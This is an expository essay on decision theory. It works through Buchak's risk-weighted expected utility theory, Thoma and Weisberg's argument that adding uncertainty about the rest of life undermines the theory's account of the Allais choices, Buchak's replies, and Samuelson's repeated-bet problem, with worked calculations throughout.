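# Thoma and Weisberg's "Risk Writ Large": Risk-Weighted Expected Utility When the Rest of Life Is Counted

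## How risk-weighted expected utility works and why it depends on how outcomes are described

Lara Buchak set out risk-weighted expected utility (REU) theory, an account of rational choice under risk, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). It is a rival to expected utility (EU) theory, the standard view among decision theorists. Under EU theory, a rational person gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much she values it. She multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Buchak thinks people may decide for themselves how much a gamble's worse outcomes should count compared with its better ones, and that EU theory leaves this out.

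Part of her case rests on simple choices between money prizes in which many people depart from EU theory and seem reasonable to do so. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) object in *Risk writ large* that a money prize never settles how a life goes. Someone who wins a million dollars may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Under REU theory, unlike EU theory, including these further uncertainties in the calculation can change which option is best. The dispute is about how often the two theories favor different options for people who face other risks whenever they make a choice.

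### The Allais gambles

The best known of these choices comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. It uses four gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| D | 89% | 11% | 0 |

People tend to choose A, the sure million, over B, and C over D. Buchak explains the reasoning in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. C and D have the same worst result and nearly the same chance of winning something, so one may as well go for the larger prize. A's worst result is a million dollars, while B's is nothing, and the chance of $5 million does not make up for that. In two early experiments by MacCrimmon (1968), which Buchak summarises in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), about 40% of subjects made the Allais choices, although writers on the paradox usually say that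 most people do. More subjects picked the Allais reasoning as the more logical, 80% in one experiment and 50% in the other.

No assignment of utilities lets an EU maximiser choose both A and C. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so we can set the utility of $0 to 0 and that of $1 million to 1, and call the utility of $5 million k. Preferring C to D requires 0.1k > 0.11, so k must be above 1.1. Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1k, so k must be below 1.1.

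The reason is easier to see if the gambles are treated as a lottery with 100 tickets. Tickets 1 to 89 pay $1 million under both A and B, and nothing under both C and D. On the last eleven tickets, A and D both pay $1 million each, while B and C both pay $5 million on the same ten tickets and nothing on the other. So the choice between A and B differs from the choice between C and D only in what the first 89 tickets pay. An EU maximiser adds up outcomes one at a time, so those tickets cancel within each choice.

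Defenders of EU theory can answer that the Allais choosers are irrational, or they can redescribe the outcomes, for instance by counting regret at having passed up a sure million as part of the outcome of winning nothing under B. Buchak accepts neither answer and changes the theory.

### The risk function

Her change is easiest to see when expected utility is calculated in steps. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, the minimum the gamble guarantees. It then adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by the probability of getting that better outcome or one better still. The total is the same as in the usual calculation. REU theory follows the same steps but applies a risk function, r, to each of those probabilities before multiplying.

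In symbols, put the utilities in order from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of an outcome at least as good as uᵢ. Then:

EU = u₁ + P₂(u₂ − u₁) + P₃(u₃ − u₂) + … + Pₙ(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function r never decreases as p rises from 0 to 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the second line reduces to the first, so EU theory is a special case. The standard risk-averse example is r(p) = p², which gives a step up with an 80% chance a weight of 0.64 and one with a 30% chance a weight of only 0.09.

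Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, illustrates this with someone choosing between a dull, stable job (utility 4) and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, slightly above the stable job's 4. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted expected utility is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, well below the stable job's 4.

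For the Allais gambles Buchak's model gives $0, $1 million and $5 million the utilities 0, 1 and 2. An EU maximiser with those utilities takes B (1.09 against 1) and C (0.2 against 0.11). With r(p) = p² the values are:

- REU(A) = 1
- REU(B) = 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- REU(C) = 0.1² × 2 = 0.02
- REU(D) = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

A now beats B and C still beats D, so the Allais preferences come out as consistent. This result does not depend on setting the largest prize's utility, k, at 2. With squared probabilities, C beats D whenever k is above 1.21, and A beats B whenever k is below 2.99. The preferences are consistent because a one-percentage-point change in probability no longer always changes the weight by the same amount. Falling from a 100% to a 99% chance of at least a million reduces the weight by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, more than nine times the reduction of 0.0121 −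 0.01 = 0.0021 from falling from 11% to 10%. Buchak shows that, for any risk function, the Allais pattern requires the first drop in weight to be larger than the second.

### The worse of two draws

If p is the chance that one try succeeds, p² is the chance that two independent tries both succeed. This gives a second way to interpret REU with r(p) = p², which makes many calculations shorter.

When r(p) = p², a gamble's REU is the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it. The worse draw is at least uᵢ exactly when both draws are, which has probability Pᵢ². To find the average by the climbing method, we start with the worst outcome's utility and add each step up multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far. Since that probability is Pᵢ², this is the same calculation as the REU formula with r(p) = p².

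The Allais values are easy to calculate by considering the worse of two draws. Under C, the worse draw is $5 million only if both draws are $5 million, which has a probability of 0.01. Since $5 million has a utility of 2, C's value is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Similarly, a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth $25 to someone who values every dollar equally, because the worse of two flips pays $100 only a quarter of the time.

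The identity is well known in mathematical finance, which uses the same kind of formula to measure the risk of investments. Bassett, Koenker and Kordas (2004), in *Pessimistic Portfolio Allocation and Choquet Expected Utility*, state that for any whole number m, a risk function of p to the power m gives the expected minimum of m independent draws. (They count probability up from the worst outcome, so their function is 1 − (1 − t)ᵐ.) Cherny and Filipović (2011), in *Concave Distortion Semigroups*, use the same fact to rank trades. An exponent such as 2.5 doesn't correspond to a possible number of draws, but a higher exponent still puts more weight on worse outcomes.

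The worse of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. So with r(p) = p², the REU of a gamble is its expected utility minus half the average gap in utility between two independent draws. For this risk function, the two theories differ only in that deduction for spread.

### What the risk function says about a person

The two-draw reading is best taken as arithmetic. Buchak's risk-averse agent has ordinary, stable beliefs about how likely things are, though Bassett and colleagues describe the person who reasons this way as a pessimist, who pictures several draws "among which he will get the worst." One of Buchak's axioms, Strong Comparative Probability, is there partly to exclude an agent who thinks an event less likely merely because it would be good for him.

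On Buchak's view, the risk function isn't a desire either. She compares two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk having nothing. EU theorists have to explain both preferences by the value of money, so they give both Alice and Bob a utility function that flattens out as the sums grow. Buchak gives Alice that utility function, but explains Bob's preference with a risk function that differs from r(p) = p. The risk function, she writes, "measures how an agent structures the realization of his aims." It represents how far a person will accept the risk of something worse for the chance of something better. In the formula, this is how much the best p-portion of outcomes matters to the decision. With r(p) = p²,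 for example, the better half of the possibilities gets a quarter of the weight.

Buchak and EU theory then disagree about whether a rational person may care where in a gamble a change falls. Suppose someone values every dollar alike and holds a bet on a fair coin. She might give up $20 on tails to gain $10 on heads when heads is the worse outcome, but refuse the same exchange when heads is the better outcome. Under EU theory, she must make the same choice in both cases. Buchak sees no inconsistency in choosing differently, since the bettor may care more about improving the worse outcome than the better one. In Buchak's view, rationality doesn't dictate that preference, just as it doesn't dictate what people should want.

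### Small worlds and grand worlds

An agent who cares about the worst and best possible outcomes of a choice needs to know what they are, and that depends on how finely she describes the outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage observed in 1954 that every decision has countless possible outcomes. Decision theorists call a description of a choice a grand-world problem if it includes everything the agent cares about, and a small-world problem if it lumps together outcomes that she values differently. Describing outcomes as money prizes nearly always makes a small-world problem. As Buchak points out, $200 spent on a bicycle may lead to better fitness or to an injury, and a house bought with $1 million may come with a lifelong friend next door or with lead in the soil.

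Thoma and Weisberg use a small example to show that lumping outcomes together, which is harmless for an EU maximiser, can change how an REU maximiser values a gamble. The gamble has three outcomes, with utilities 0, 1 and 2, each with probability one third. With r(p) = p², its REU is (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. If the lower two outcomes are merged, the merged outcome is a coin flip between 0 and 1, whose risk-weighted value is (1/2)² = 1/4. The gamble then gives 1/4 with probability two thirds and 2 with probability one third, so its REU is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Its value has fallen by a fifth, although only the description has changed. An REU maximiser would therefore prefer the gamble to a sure utility of 1/2 under the first description, but prefer the sure utility under the second.

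Under EU theory, the three-outcome gamble has an expected utility of (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. Merging the lower two outcomes, which average 1/2, also gives an expected utility of 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. Any grouping gives the same result, because multiplying a group's average utility by the group's total probability restores the sum of the original terms. EU theory is therefore partition invariant, while REU theory is partition sensitive, meaning that its evaluation of a gamble can change when the outcomes are grouped more coarsely or more finely.

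The merged outcome would need a utility of 3/8, rather than 1/4, to keep the total at 5/9. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, rewrites the formula so that each outcome's utility has its own weight, here 5/9 for the 0, 3/9 for the 1 and 1/9 for the 2, and those weights imply the 3/8. He also extends the theory to allow infinite weights, but this doesn't remove the sensitivity to how outcomes are described, and he merges only outcomes with equal utility.

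Even 3/8 doesn't work as a general value for the coin flip. If we replace the 2 in the example with −1, both results of the flip are better than the third outcome, and the value that preserves the total is 1/4. Buchak makes the same point about all "sub-gambles", her term for consequences that are themselves gambles over further outcomes. They have no fixed utility in her theory, because what a sub-gamble adds depends on the gamble around it. Anyone who assigns them fixed values and then applies the formula will get wrong answers.

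Buchak therefore restricts the theory to final outcomes, whose value to the agent, in a phrase from her book that Thoma and Weisberg quote, "does not depend on any additional assumptions about the world." She admits that this requires an REU maximiser to know more before deciding than an EU maximiser, who can work with averages. She counts this in the theory's favour because the values of final outcomes are what ultimately matters in a decision. That is a fair answer for someone who already accepts that spread matters, since an average hides the information such a person wants. But the restriction applies to the Allais gambles too. The value of 0.9901 for B, just short of A's 1, comes from treating $1 million as a final outcome with a utility of exactly 1. By Buchak's own standard, $1 million is a sub-gamble, so Thoma and Weisberg repeat the calculation with a spread of possible lives around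 each prize.

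## The Allais gambles with the rest of a life included

Thoma and Weisberg begin with someone who hasn't yet won anything. Her life may go roughly as she expects, or much better or worse. Since the result depends on many separate events, they represent it with a normal distribution, or bell curve. The curve is centred on 0, the utility Buchak assigns to winning nothing, and about two thirds of possible lives fall within one standard deviation, σ, of the centre. Winning $1 million moves the centre to 1, and winning $5 million moves it to 2. Thoma and Weisberg use σ = 0.2 for all three curves.

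Gamble A is now a single curve around 1. B is a mixture, with 1% of its probability around 0, 89% around 1 and 10% around 2, and C and D are mixtures of the same sort. The average utility of each gamble is the same as before. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted values are:

| Gamble | σ = 0 (money as the final outcome) | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.944 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.990 | 0.945 | 0.900 |
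| C | 0.020 | −0.026 | −0.073 |
| D | 0.012 | −0.033 | −0.079 |

C still beats D, but B beats A when σ = 0.2. An EU maximiser with the same utilities would make the same choices. Buchak states her theory for gambles with finitely many outcomes, but the result doesn't depend on the smooth curves. Thoma and Weisberg get the same values when they replace each curve with 101 possible utilities between −5 and 5.

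### Why the sure million loses its lead

We can work out these values by hand, because with r(p) = p² a gamble's REU is the average of the worse of two draws. When both draws come from the same normal curve, the worse one is on average σ/√π below the centre, which is 0.113 for σ = 0.2. Both draws from A always come from the same curve, so:

REU(A) = 1 − σ/√π

Two draws from B may involve different prizes. If σ is small, the curves hardly overlap, so the worse draw is almost always the one with the smaller prize. On average it is at the centre of that prize's curve, with nothing to deduct. The deduction applies only when both draws involve the same prize, which has a probability of 0.01² + 0.89² + 0.1² = 0.8022. So:

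REU(B) = 0.9901 − 0.8022σ/√π

Uncertainty about the rest of life therefore lowers the value of B only about four fifths as much as it lowers the value of A. A starts 0.0099 ahead and falls behind once 0.1978σ/√π exceeds that lead, at a σ of about 0.089. The deductions are 0.82σ/√π for C and 0.8042σ/√π for D, so close that C keeps most of its small lead.

As σ grows further, the curves overlap and the short formula for B no longer holds, but the same method still works. REU(A) − REU(B) falls from +0.0099 at σ = 0 to about −0.012 at 0.2, −0.041 at 0.5 and −0.0625 at 1. It tends towards −0.09, the difference in expected utility between A and B.

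Thoma and Weisberg call the theory's verdict "risk-seeking", which is a little misleading. The agent still values A at 0.887, below its average utility of 1, because of its spread. She deducts more for B's spread, but the difference between the two deductions has shrunk from 0.0999 to 0.0776. Since B's average utility is 0.09 higher than A's, she now prefers B.

### Looking for a risk function that works

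A more cautious agent might still choose A, so Thoma and Weisberg tried risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ, with x running from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.01. At σ = 0.2, the agent does come to prefer A to B, but only at exponents above 2.57, and by x = 2.57 she already prefers D to C. Lives without a prize include some very bad ones, and D makes those lives slightly less likely than C does. The more weight she puts on bad outcomes, the more this difference matters to her compared with C's larger prize.

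With smaller spreads, some exponents do give the Allais preferences:

| σ | Exponents that give A over B and C over D |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1.76 to 7.27 |
| 0.1 | 2.05 to almost 2.9 |
| 0.15 | a range somewhere between 2.2 and 2.7 |
| 0.19 | a range somewhere between 2.5 and 2.6 |
| 0.2 | none |

The first row follows from the formulas for money prizes alone, and the others come from Thoma and Weisberg's search. Even a σ of 0.1 removes most of the range.

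The exponents that remain are also high. Someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $299. With an exponent of 2.55, she would refuse unless she could win more than about $485. These examples treat dollars as final outcomes, so they show how cautious the agent is when nothing else is at stake.

The model unrealistically makes a millionaire's life as unpredictable as anyone else's. Money protects people against many setbacks, so Thoma and Weisberg also tried smaller spreads for larger prizes. Their example uses a σ of 0.4 for winning nothing, 0.2 for $1 million and 0.1 for $5 million. But the four values they print for it are those for σ = 0.1 throughout. The correct values are 0.887 for A, 0.900 for B, −0.163 for C and −0.168 for D, so the agent still takes B and C.

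In a wider search, Thoma and Weisberg found that the only combinations that work have exponents between 2.1 and 2.7 and very small spreads for the two prizes. This is because, as the hand calculation shows, A's value and most of B's depend only on the spread of a life with $1 million. With r(p) = p², making a life without the money more unpredictable barely affects the comparison. Thoma and Weisberg also doubt that such a model would give the right explanation even if it worked. People choose A because it guarantees them $1 million, and the protection that wealth gives against later setbacks is a separate advantage.

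### How safe a million dollars would have to be

Buchak's defenders could say that the million is safe enough, even if it isn't perfectly safe. Thoma and Weisberg answer with a dilemma. If σ is around 0.1, the agent must be absurdly confident about her future. If it is just under 0.2, only a narrow range of quite extreme risk functions produces the Allais preferences. They object that a very common preference shouldn't depend on such an unusual attitude to risk, which they call the "Joe Average" problem.

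Thoma and Weisberg consider even σ = 0.2 generous to Buchak. The million is then worth five standard deviations, so the agent must be more than 99.99997% sure that her life without it will be worse than the average life with it. But this compares an uncertain life with an average one. If we compare two uncertain lives whose luck is independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.2√2, or about 0.28, and the life with the money turns out better with a probability of about 0.9998.

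A one in 5,000 chance that the poorer life goes better is easier to believe than one in 3.5 million, but it still seems low given how much illness, bereavement or a failed marriage can matter. A chance of 1% requires a σ of about 0.30, well above the value at which the last exponent fails. At σ = 0.1, the chance is less than one in a trillion even on this gentler comparison. So the first half of the dilemma holds up, although the 99.99997% figure makes it look stronger than it needs to be.

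The "Joe Average" problem depends on how common the Allais pattern is. Researchers disagree about how common a related pattern is, the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure prize to a larger risky one but switch when the chances of winning both fall in the same proportion. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a review in which 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the effect. But the usual test is biased against EU theory when people choose partly at random, and a study that asked people to value gambles rather than choose between them found little sign of the effect in its aggregate data. If the Allais preferences turned out to be less common than people suppose, a narrow range of risk functions would be less of a problem for Buchak, but explaining those preferences would also be a smaller achievement.

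Thoma and Weisberg argue that a defender of REU theory needs to produce a plausible model that accommodates the Allais preferences. They don't claim to have proved that the two are incompatible. Risk functions with other shapes may do better than powers of p, and there are surely more realistic ways to add the rest of a life to the gambles.

### Leaving the rest of life out

Another option is to let people treat the million as a guaranteed gain, since most of them seem to think of it that way. Thoma and Weisberg give two reasons against this. First, a person values how things actually turn out, so a description that covers only the money leaves out what she is trying to achieve. Second, any further detail that could change her decision is relevant to it.

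The philosopher Edward McClennen took a more permissive view. He argued that everyone has to stop considering consequences at some point, and that a person may leave whatever lies beyond her chosen point unexamined. Thoma and Weisberg reply that the same person will care about what lies beyond that point in other choices, such as what interest her million would earn or whether a disease would keep her from enjoying it. On McClennen's view, what she ultimately values would have to change from one choice to the next.

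Nobody can list every way a life might go, so people need shortcuts. Thoma and Weisberg argue that EU theory is the better shortcut, even for someone who accepts REU theory. Buchak herself says that, given plausible assumptions, EU and REU maximisers make much the same choices in grand-world problems. Since EU theory gives the same answer for the small-world problem as for the grand-world one, a simple EU calculation comes close to what a full REU calculation would recommend. In the model with σ = 0.2, the full REU calculation favours B and C. A quick EU calculation with three money prizes does too, while a quick REU calculation wrongly favours A.

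Briggs (2015), in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, describes a similar drawback for people who model decisions. The sure-thing principle is the rule by which the first 89 tickets cancel within each Allais choice. Briggs argues that theorists can use this principle to reduce grand-world decisions to small-world ones, and that they lose this useful tool if they adopt REU theory.

### Buchak's skewed lives

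Buchak accepts that her theory applies to grand-world problems, but she first replies that she thinks the model's utility of 2 for $5 million is too high for most people. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, for example, $5 million is worth less than twice as much as $1 million to anyone who starts with under about $340,000. When she lowers the utility to 1.3, the Allais preferences return with r(p) = p² and σ = 0.1.

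The Allais preferences only just return, because lowering the value of $5 million makes C less attractive as well as B. C now beats D by only about 0.000009. Even at the most favourable value for $5 million, about 1.35, one of the two preferences fails once σ exceeds about 0.155. If utility is logarithmic, a value of 1.3 also requires a starting wealth of about $4,800, so it suits few people. Buchak concedes that this first change doesn't deal with the complaint about implausible security.

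So she also changes the shape of the curves. She thinks a million dollars makes the worst possible lives much less likely without narrowing the range of possible lives, and may even widen that range. She therefore has the curves for lives with either prize peak at a high value, with a long tail of worse outcomes. The curve for lives without a prize peaks at a low value, with a long tail of better outcomes. With what she calls a variance of 0.17 and a skew of 5 in each direction, r(p) = p² again gives the Allais preferences. The curves now overlap more than before. A life without the money has a 0.3% chance of being better than 0.5, and a life with $1 million has the same chance of being worse than 0.5.

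The code in her appendix shows that the "skew" of 5 is the shape parameter of a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve pulled to one side, and that 0.17 is its scale parameter, not its standard deviation. The two are equal for an ordinary normal curve, but pulling the curve to one side makes it narrower. With a shape of 5 and a scale of 0.17, the standard deviation is only about 0.106, hardly more than the 0.1 that Buchak agrees is too small.

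The long tails make the model more believable than a normal curve with σ = 0.1. If luck in the two lives is independent, the life without the money turns out better about once in 16,000 cases, compared with less than once in a trillion with the normal curve. But that is still rarer than the one in 5,000 for a normal curve with σ = 0.2, which Thoma and Weisberg already consider too low. The reply shows that the shape of the curves matters and that normal curves may be a poor choice, but it doesn't supply the plausible model Thoma and Weisberg asked for. Buchak calls such possibilities speculative, because nobody knows how people who make the Allais choices picture a million dollars.

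### Sure prizes by stipulation

In her second reply, which doesn't depend on these numbers, Buchak compares the Allais gambles to the trolley problem, in which people say whether they would pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley. Someone who answers that he would jump onto the tracks himself hasn't accepted the terms of the question. Likewise, she argues, people who consider the Allais gambles are meant to ignore the chance that a million dollars turns out badly, and to treat the prizes as stand-ins for things they value for their own sake. For people who do this, the simple version of the problem is the grand-world version.

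She supports this with the reasons people give. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, tested 38 businesspeople. Many of them found the Allais reasoning more logical, and that reasoning stressed that A is safer than B, which suggests that they saw the million as a sure thing. But after discussing the problem with the experimenter, a substantial portion of them endorsed the choices and reasoning that fit EU theory.

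Buchak also points to studies that replace money with grades or health, which people are more likely to value for their own sake. Oliver (2003), in *A quantitative and qualitative test of the Allais paradox using health outcomes*, asked 38 staff of a health-related organisation in London to imagine an illness that would soon kill them without treatment. One treatment guaranteed 12 years in full health. The other gave an 89% chance of 12 years, a 10% chance of 18 years and a 1% chance of immediate death. In a second comparison, they rated an 11% chance of 12 years against a 10% chance of 18 years, with immediate death otherwise in both cases.

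Fourteen of the 38 people showed the Allais pattern and only three showed its reverse, so random mistakes are unlikely to explain the result. Mistakes were probably common, though, since twelve people rated the treatments differently when they saw one of the two comparisons again.

Only seven of the fourteen gave reasons for both ratings, and five of those seven said the certainty of a good outcome was the overriding factor. Buchak finds signs of REU-style weighting in two people's answers. Two others seemed to treat the guaranteed years as something they might lose, which she considers irrational, and three showed signs of both. Seven people are too few to show how common each kind of reasoning is, but the answers fit her more modest claim that some people reason as her theory describes.

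Other experiments complicate this explanation. Oliver (2003), in *Testing rank-dependent utility theory for health outcomes*, tested theories that, like REU theory, weight outcomes by rank. They could explain departures from EU theory when one option was certain, but he found no evidence that they improved on EU theory when both options were risky. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, made the paradox disappear by splitting outcomes into separately listed parts. Splitting an outcome into identical parts doesn't change a gamble's value in REU theory, so a risk function can't explain that result. But Oliver split the guaranteed 12 years into separate parts in his first study and still found the Allais pattern, so presentation can't be the whole explanation either.

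Health isn't quite a final outcome either, since two people can have 12 healthy years and lead very different lives. The Allais prizes would be final only if the chooser faced no other uncertainty about anything they cared about. Thoma and Weisberg suggest one such case, in which God offers the gambles on the last day of someone's life and pays out in heavenly utility. Buchak's theory can explain why a person might choose A and C in that case.

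She thinks that is enough, since hardly anyone will ever face the Allais gambles and they matter because they reveal a reasonable concern with worse outcomes that EU theory leaves out. She accepts that if people are really choosing between whole lives, the usual argument for A is "misapplied" and her theory doesn't support their preference. On her second reply, then, the Allais choices are still evidence about an idealised case, but they aren't advice for someone offered a real million dollars. With r(p) = p² and a σ of 0.2, her theory still implies that this person should take B.

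## A favourable bet offered a hundred times

Unlike the Allais gambles, the same smaller risks come up repeatedly in everyone's life. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss. They would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. Samuelson (1963) reports in *Risk and Uncertainty* that one colleague refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain," but was willing to take a hundred such bets.

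Both answers seem sensible. A hundred bets win $5,000 on average, and the colleague loses money overall only if he wins 33 or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04%. Samuelson thought his colleague was making a mistake. He proved that an EU maximiser can't give both answers if he would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he might reach during the series, from $9,900 below his present wealth to $19,800 above it. The proof starts with the last bet, which lowers the maximiser's expected utility whatever the first 99 have done to his wealth. He would therefore do better with 99 bets than with 100, and by the same reasoning better with 98 than with 99, and so on down to none.

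Samuelson warned that the result may fail if the colleague would accept the bet once he was richer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting a long series of individually unacceptable bets can be consistent with EU theory. Economists usually assume that people become less averse to a given risk as they get richer, but that assumption isn't enough to produce this pattern. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, shows that for small bets, such people need more wealth to accept a series than to accept a single bet.

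Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, explains that if the colleague really would refuse at every level of wealth, EU theory implies that he has a very odd attitude to money. To refuse the bet, an EU maximiser must value the dollars in the $200 gain, on average, at most half as much as the dollars in the $100 loss. For him to refuse at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar must keep halving as he gets richer. Once he has gained $2,000, another dollar adds at most 0.2% of the utility of a dollar he might lose now, so he would have almost no use for another $5,000.

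### The value of a series

REU theory can explain both answers without this collapse in the value of money. Suppose the colleague values every dollar equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². One bet is then worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −$25, so he refuses it. We can value a longer series in the same way, by treating it as one gamble over the total winnings:

| Number of bets | Value of the series | Value per bet | Value added by the last bet |
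|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25.00 | −$25.00 | −$25.00 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 | $12.50 |
| 3 | $9.38 | $3.13 | $21.88 |
| 4 | $35.94 | $8.98 | $26.56 |
| 10 | $235.70 | $23.57 | $36.09 |
| 100 | about $4,155 | $41.55 | $45.75 |

He should also refuse a series of two bets, as Samuelson's colleague did in the story, but accept a series of three or more. Thoma gives the value of a hundred bets as $4,004.56, about $150 below the exact figure. She may have used a normal approximation without the usual half-step correction, which would give about $4,004. The difference doesn't affect her argument.

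The average winnings grow in proportion to the number of bets, n, but the deduction for spread grows only with √n, because wins and losses partly cancel out. A series of n bets has a standard deviation of $150√n, so the σ/√π deduction that applied to Thoma and Weisberg's curves is roughly $85√n. Dividing by n gives a value per bet of roughly 50 − 85/√n dollars, which approaches the $50 that an EU maximiser with the same utilities would assign.

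Buchak proves a more general result in her book, known as the repetition theorem. As someone repeats a gamble, the REU per repetition approaches the gamble's expected utility, provided that the repetitions are independent and the result of one doesn't affect how much she values the results of the others. More cautious people need more repetitions, but even with r(p) = p¹⁰, a little over twenty of Samuelson's bets are enough to make the series attractive.

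Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2, which would divide the risk instead of adding to it. An EU maximiser with a smooth utility function accepts any favourable bet if the stakes are low enough. The REU maximiser in the table doesn't, since a single bet of $1 against $2 is worth −25 cents to him. REU theory can therefore explain caution about small bets that EU theory can't, but this caution disappears when the REU maximiser considers enough of them together.

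### Thoma's argument

Samuelson's colleague looks like a good example for Buchak, because her theory makes sense of both his answers. Thoma argues that it actually counts against her. Her argument has four premises:

1. A life contains a long series of risky choices.
2. A rational person is resolute, which means that she chooses the best overall plan at the start and carries it out.
3. She should choose as she would in her grand-world problem, which includes all the choices she will face in her life.
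4. When a risk-averse REU maximiser plans for a lifetime of small-stakes choices, her best plan is roughly the one an EU maximiser would choose.

She should therefore treat small risks roughly as an EU maximiser would. So if the colleague expects many similar choices, he should accept Samuelson's single bet. Thoma suggests that he was probably already taking less favourable bets every day by keeping his retirement savings in stocks.

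People rarely choose a hundred gambles at once, but they often face them one after another. Thoma gives the example of travelling to work. Cycling always takes the same time, while the train may arrive late or leave time for a coffee. Suppose the train is as good a gamble as Samuelson's bet. A resolute REU maximiser with r(p) = p² who plans two journeys at a time will cycle, but one who plans three at a time will take the train. Adding a risky choice of lunch to a plan for two journeys can also make her switch to the train, even though lunch has no effect on the journey.

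This is why the third premise matters. Thoma takes it from the decision theorist James Joyce, who holds that a choice based on a simplified description is rational only if the person has good reason to think she would make the same choice with everything included. An EU maximiser often has such a reason when gambles are independent, because their expected utilities add up, but an REU maximiser doesn't.

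The fourth premise goes further than the repetition theorem, which covers only repetitions of the same gamble. For a mixture of different small gambles, Thoma writes only that "we can speculate" about a similar result. She supports this by treating everything a person does in a typical day or month as one large gamble, which then repeats. She also points out that independent risks partly cancel out over a lifetime. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* has since offered a proof for varied gambles, with exceptions that include very high stakes.

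Thoma's conclusion is also limited to small stakes, so it doesn't directly cover the Allais gambles. For those, she claims only that Buchak's defenders have to show that the theory still works once they include a person's other choices.

### Resolute and sophisticated choice

The second premise is controversial because a resolute person may have to do something she would rather not do when the time comes. The main alternative is sophisticated choice, in which a person predicts what she will choose later and makes the best choice now given that prediction.

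Two bets are enough to show the difference if we raise the prize from $200 to $250. With r(p) = p², one bet is worth −$12.50 and two together are worth $18.75. Suppose someone decides about one bet today and another tomorrow, and learns both results at the end. She can take both bets, only today's, only tomorrow's or neither.

If she is resolute, she compares these plans today and finds that taking both is best. She accepts today's bet, and tomorrow she accepts the other one as planned.

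If she is sophisticated, she begins with tomorrow's decision. On Thoma's definition, a sophisticated person treats each decision as if it were the first in a series, whatever she has chosen before. Tomorrow she will therefore see a single bet worth −$12.50 and refuse it. That would leave today's bet on its own too, so she also refuses it. She ends up with neither bet, although she would have preferred both.

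The same reasoning leads a sophisticated colleague to refuse all hundred of Samuelson's original bets. Beforehand, he would pay up to $4,155 for someone to force him to take them, even though he could take them for nothing. Many critics of EU theory want to avoid this kind of waste, so they defend resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan even when one would now prefer to abandon it. Thoma adds that on Buchak's view, only a person's utilities represent her goals, so keeping to the plan can still serve those goals. Thoma also thinks people often keep to their plans in practice, for example when they choose investments for their long-term returns.

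Thoma argues that even sophisticated people may accept the bets if they never know which one will be the last, because they then can't reason backwards from a fixed end. Whether they accept depends on whether they expect to accept later bets, and either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Someone who expects to accept later bets has a reason to accept this one, whereas someone who expects to refuse them is in effect facing this bet alone, so she refuses it too.

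### When the results arrive

Thoma assumes for simplicity that the colleague learns his total winnings only at the end. She says in a note that this assumption makes no difference if he is sophisticated, since he refuses every bet either way. That is true on her definition of sophistication, but only because he ignores the bets he has already accepted.

If the person accepts the first of the two $250 bets today and doesn't yet know the result, she still holds an open bet tomorrow. If she counts it, tomorrow's choice is between having one bet, worth −$12.50, and having two, worth $18.75. She will accept the second bet, and because she can predict this today, she accepts the first one too. If she instead learns today's result straight away, she is either $250 richer or $100 poorer by tomorrow. Either way, the second bet on its own lowers the value of her position by $12.50, so she refuses both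 bets.

A sophisticated person who counts unresolved bets will accept all hundred of Samuelson's original bets. The last column of the table shows that another bet always adds value for someone who already holds at least one. If he accepts the first bet, he will therefore accept the other 99, and the series is worth about $4,155. If he refuses the first, he will still accept the 99 that follow, but those are worth about $4,109, so he does better to accept the first.

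If sophisticated choice just means planning around one's own future choices, it doesn't require people to ignore risks they still face. Ignoring those risks also fits badly with Thoma's third premise, which requires people to consider everything relevant. Counting them would help her case, because her conclusion would then need resolute choice less often. Careers and savings can take decades to turn out well or badly, and people make many other choices in the meantime.

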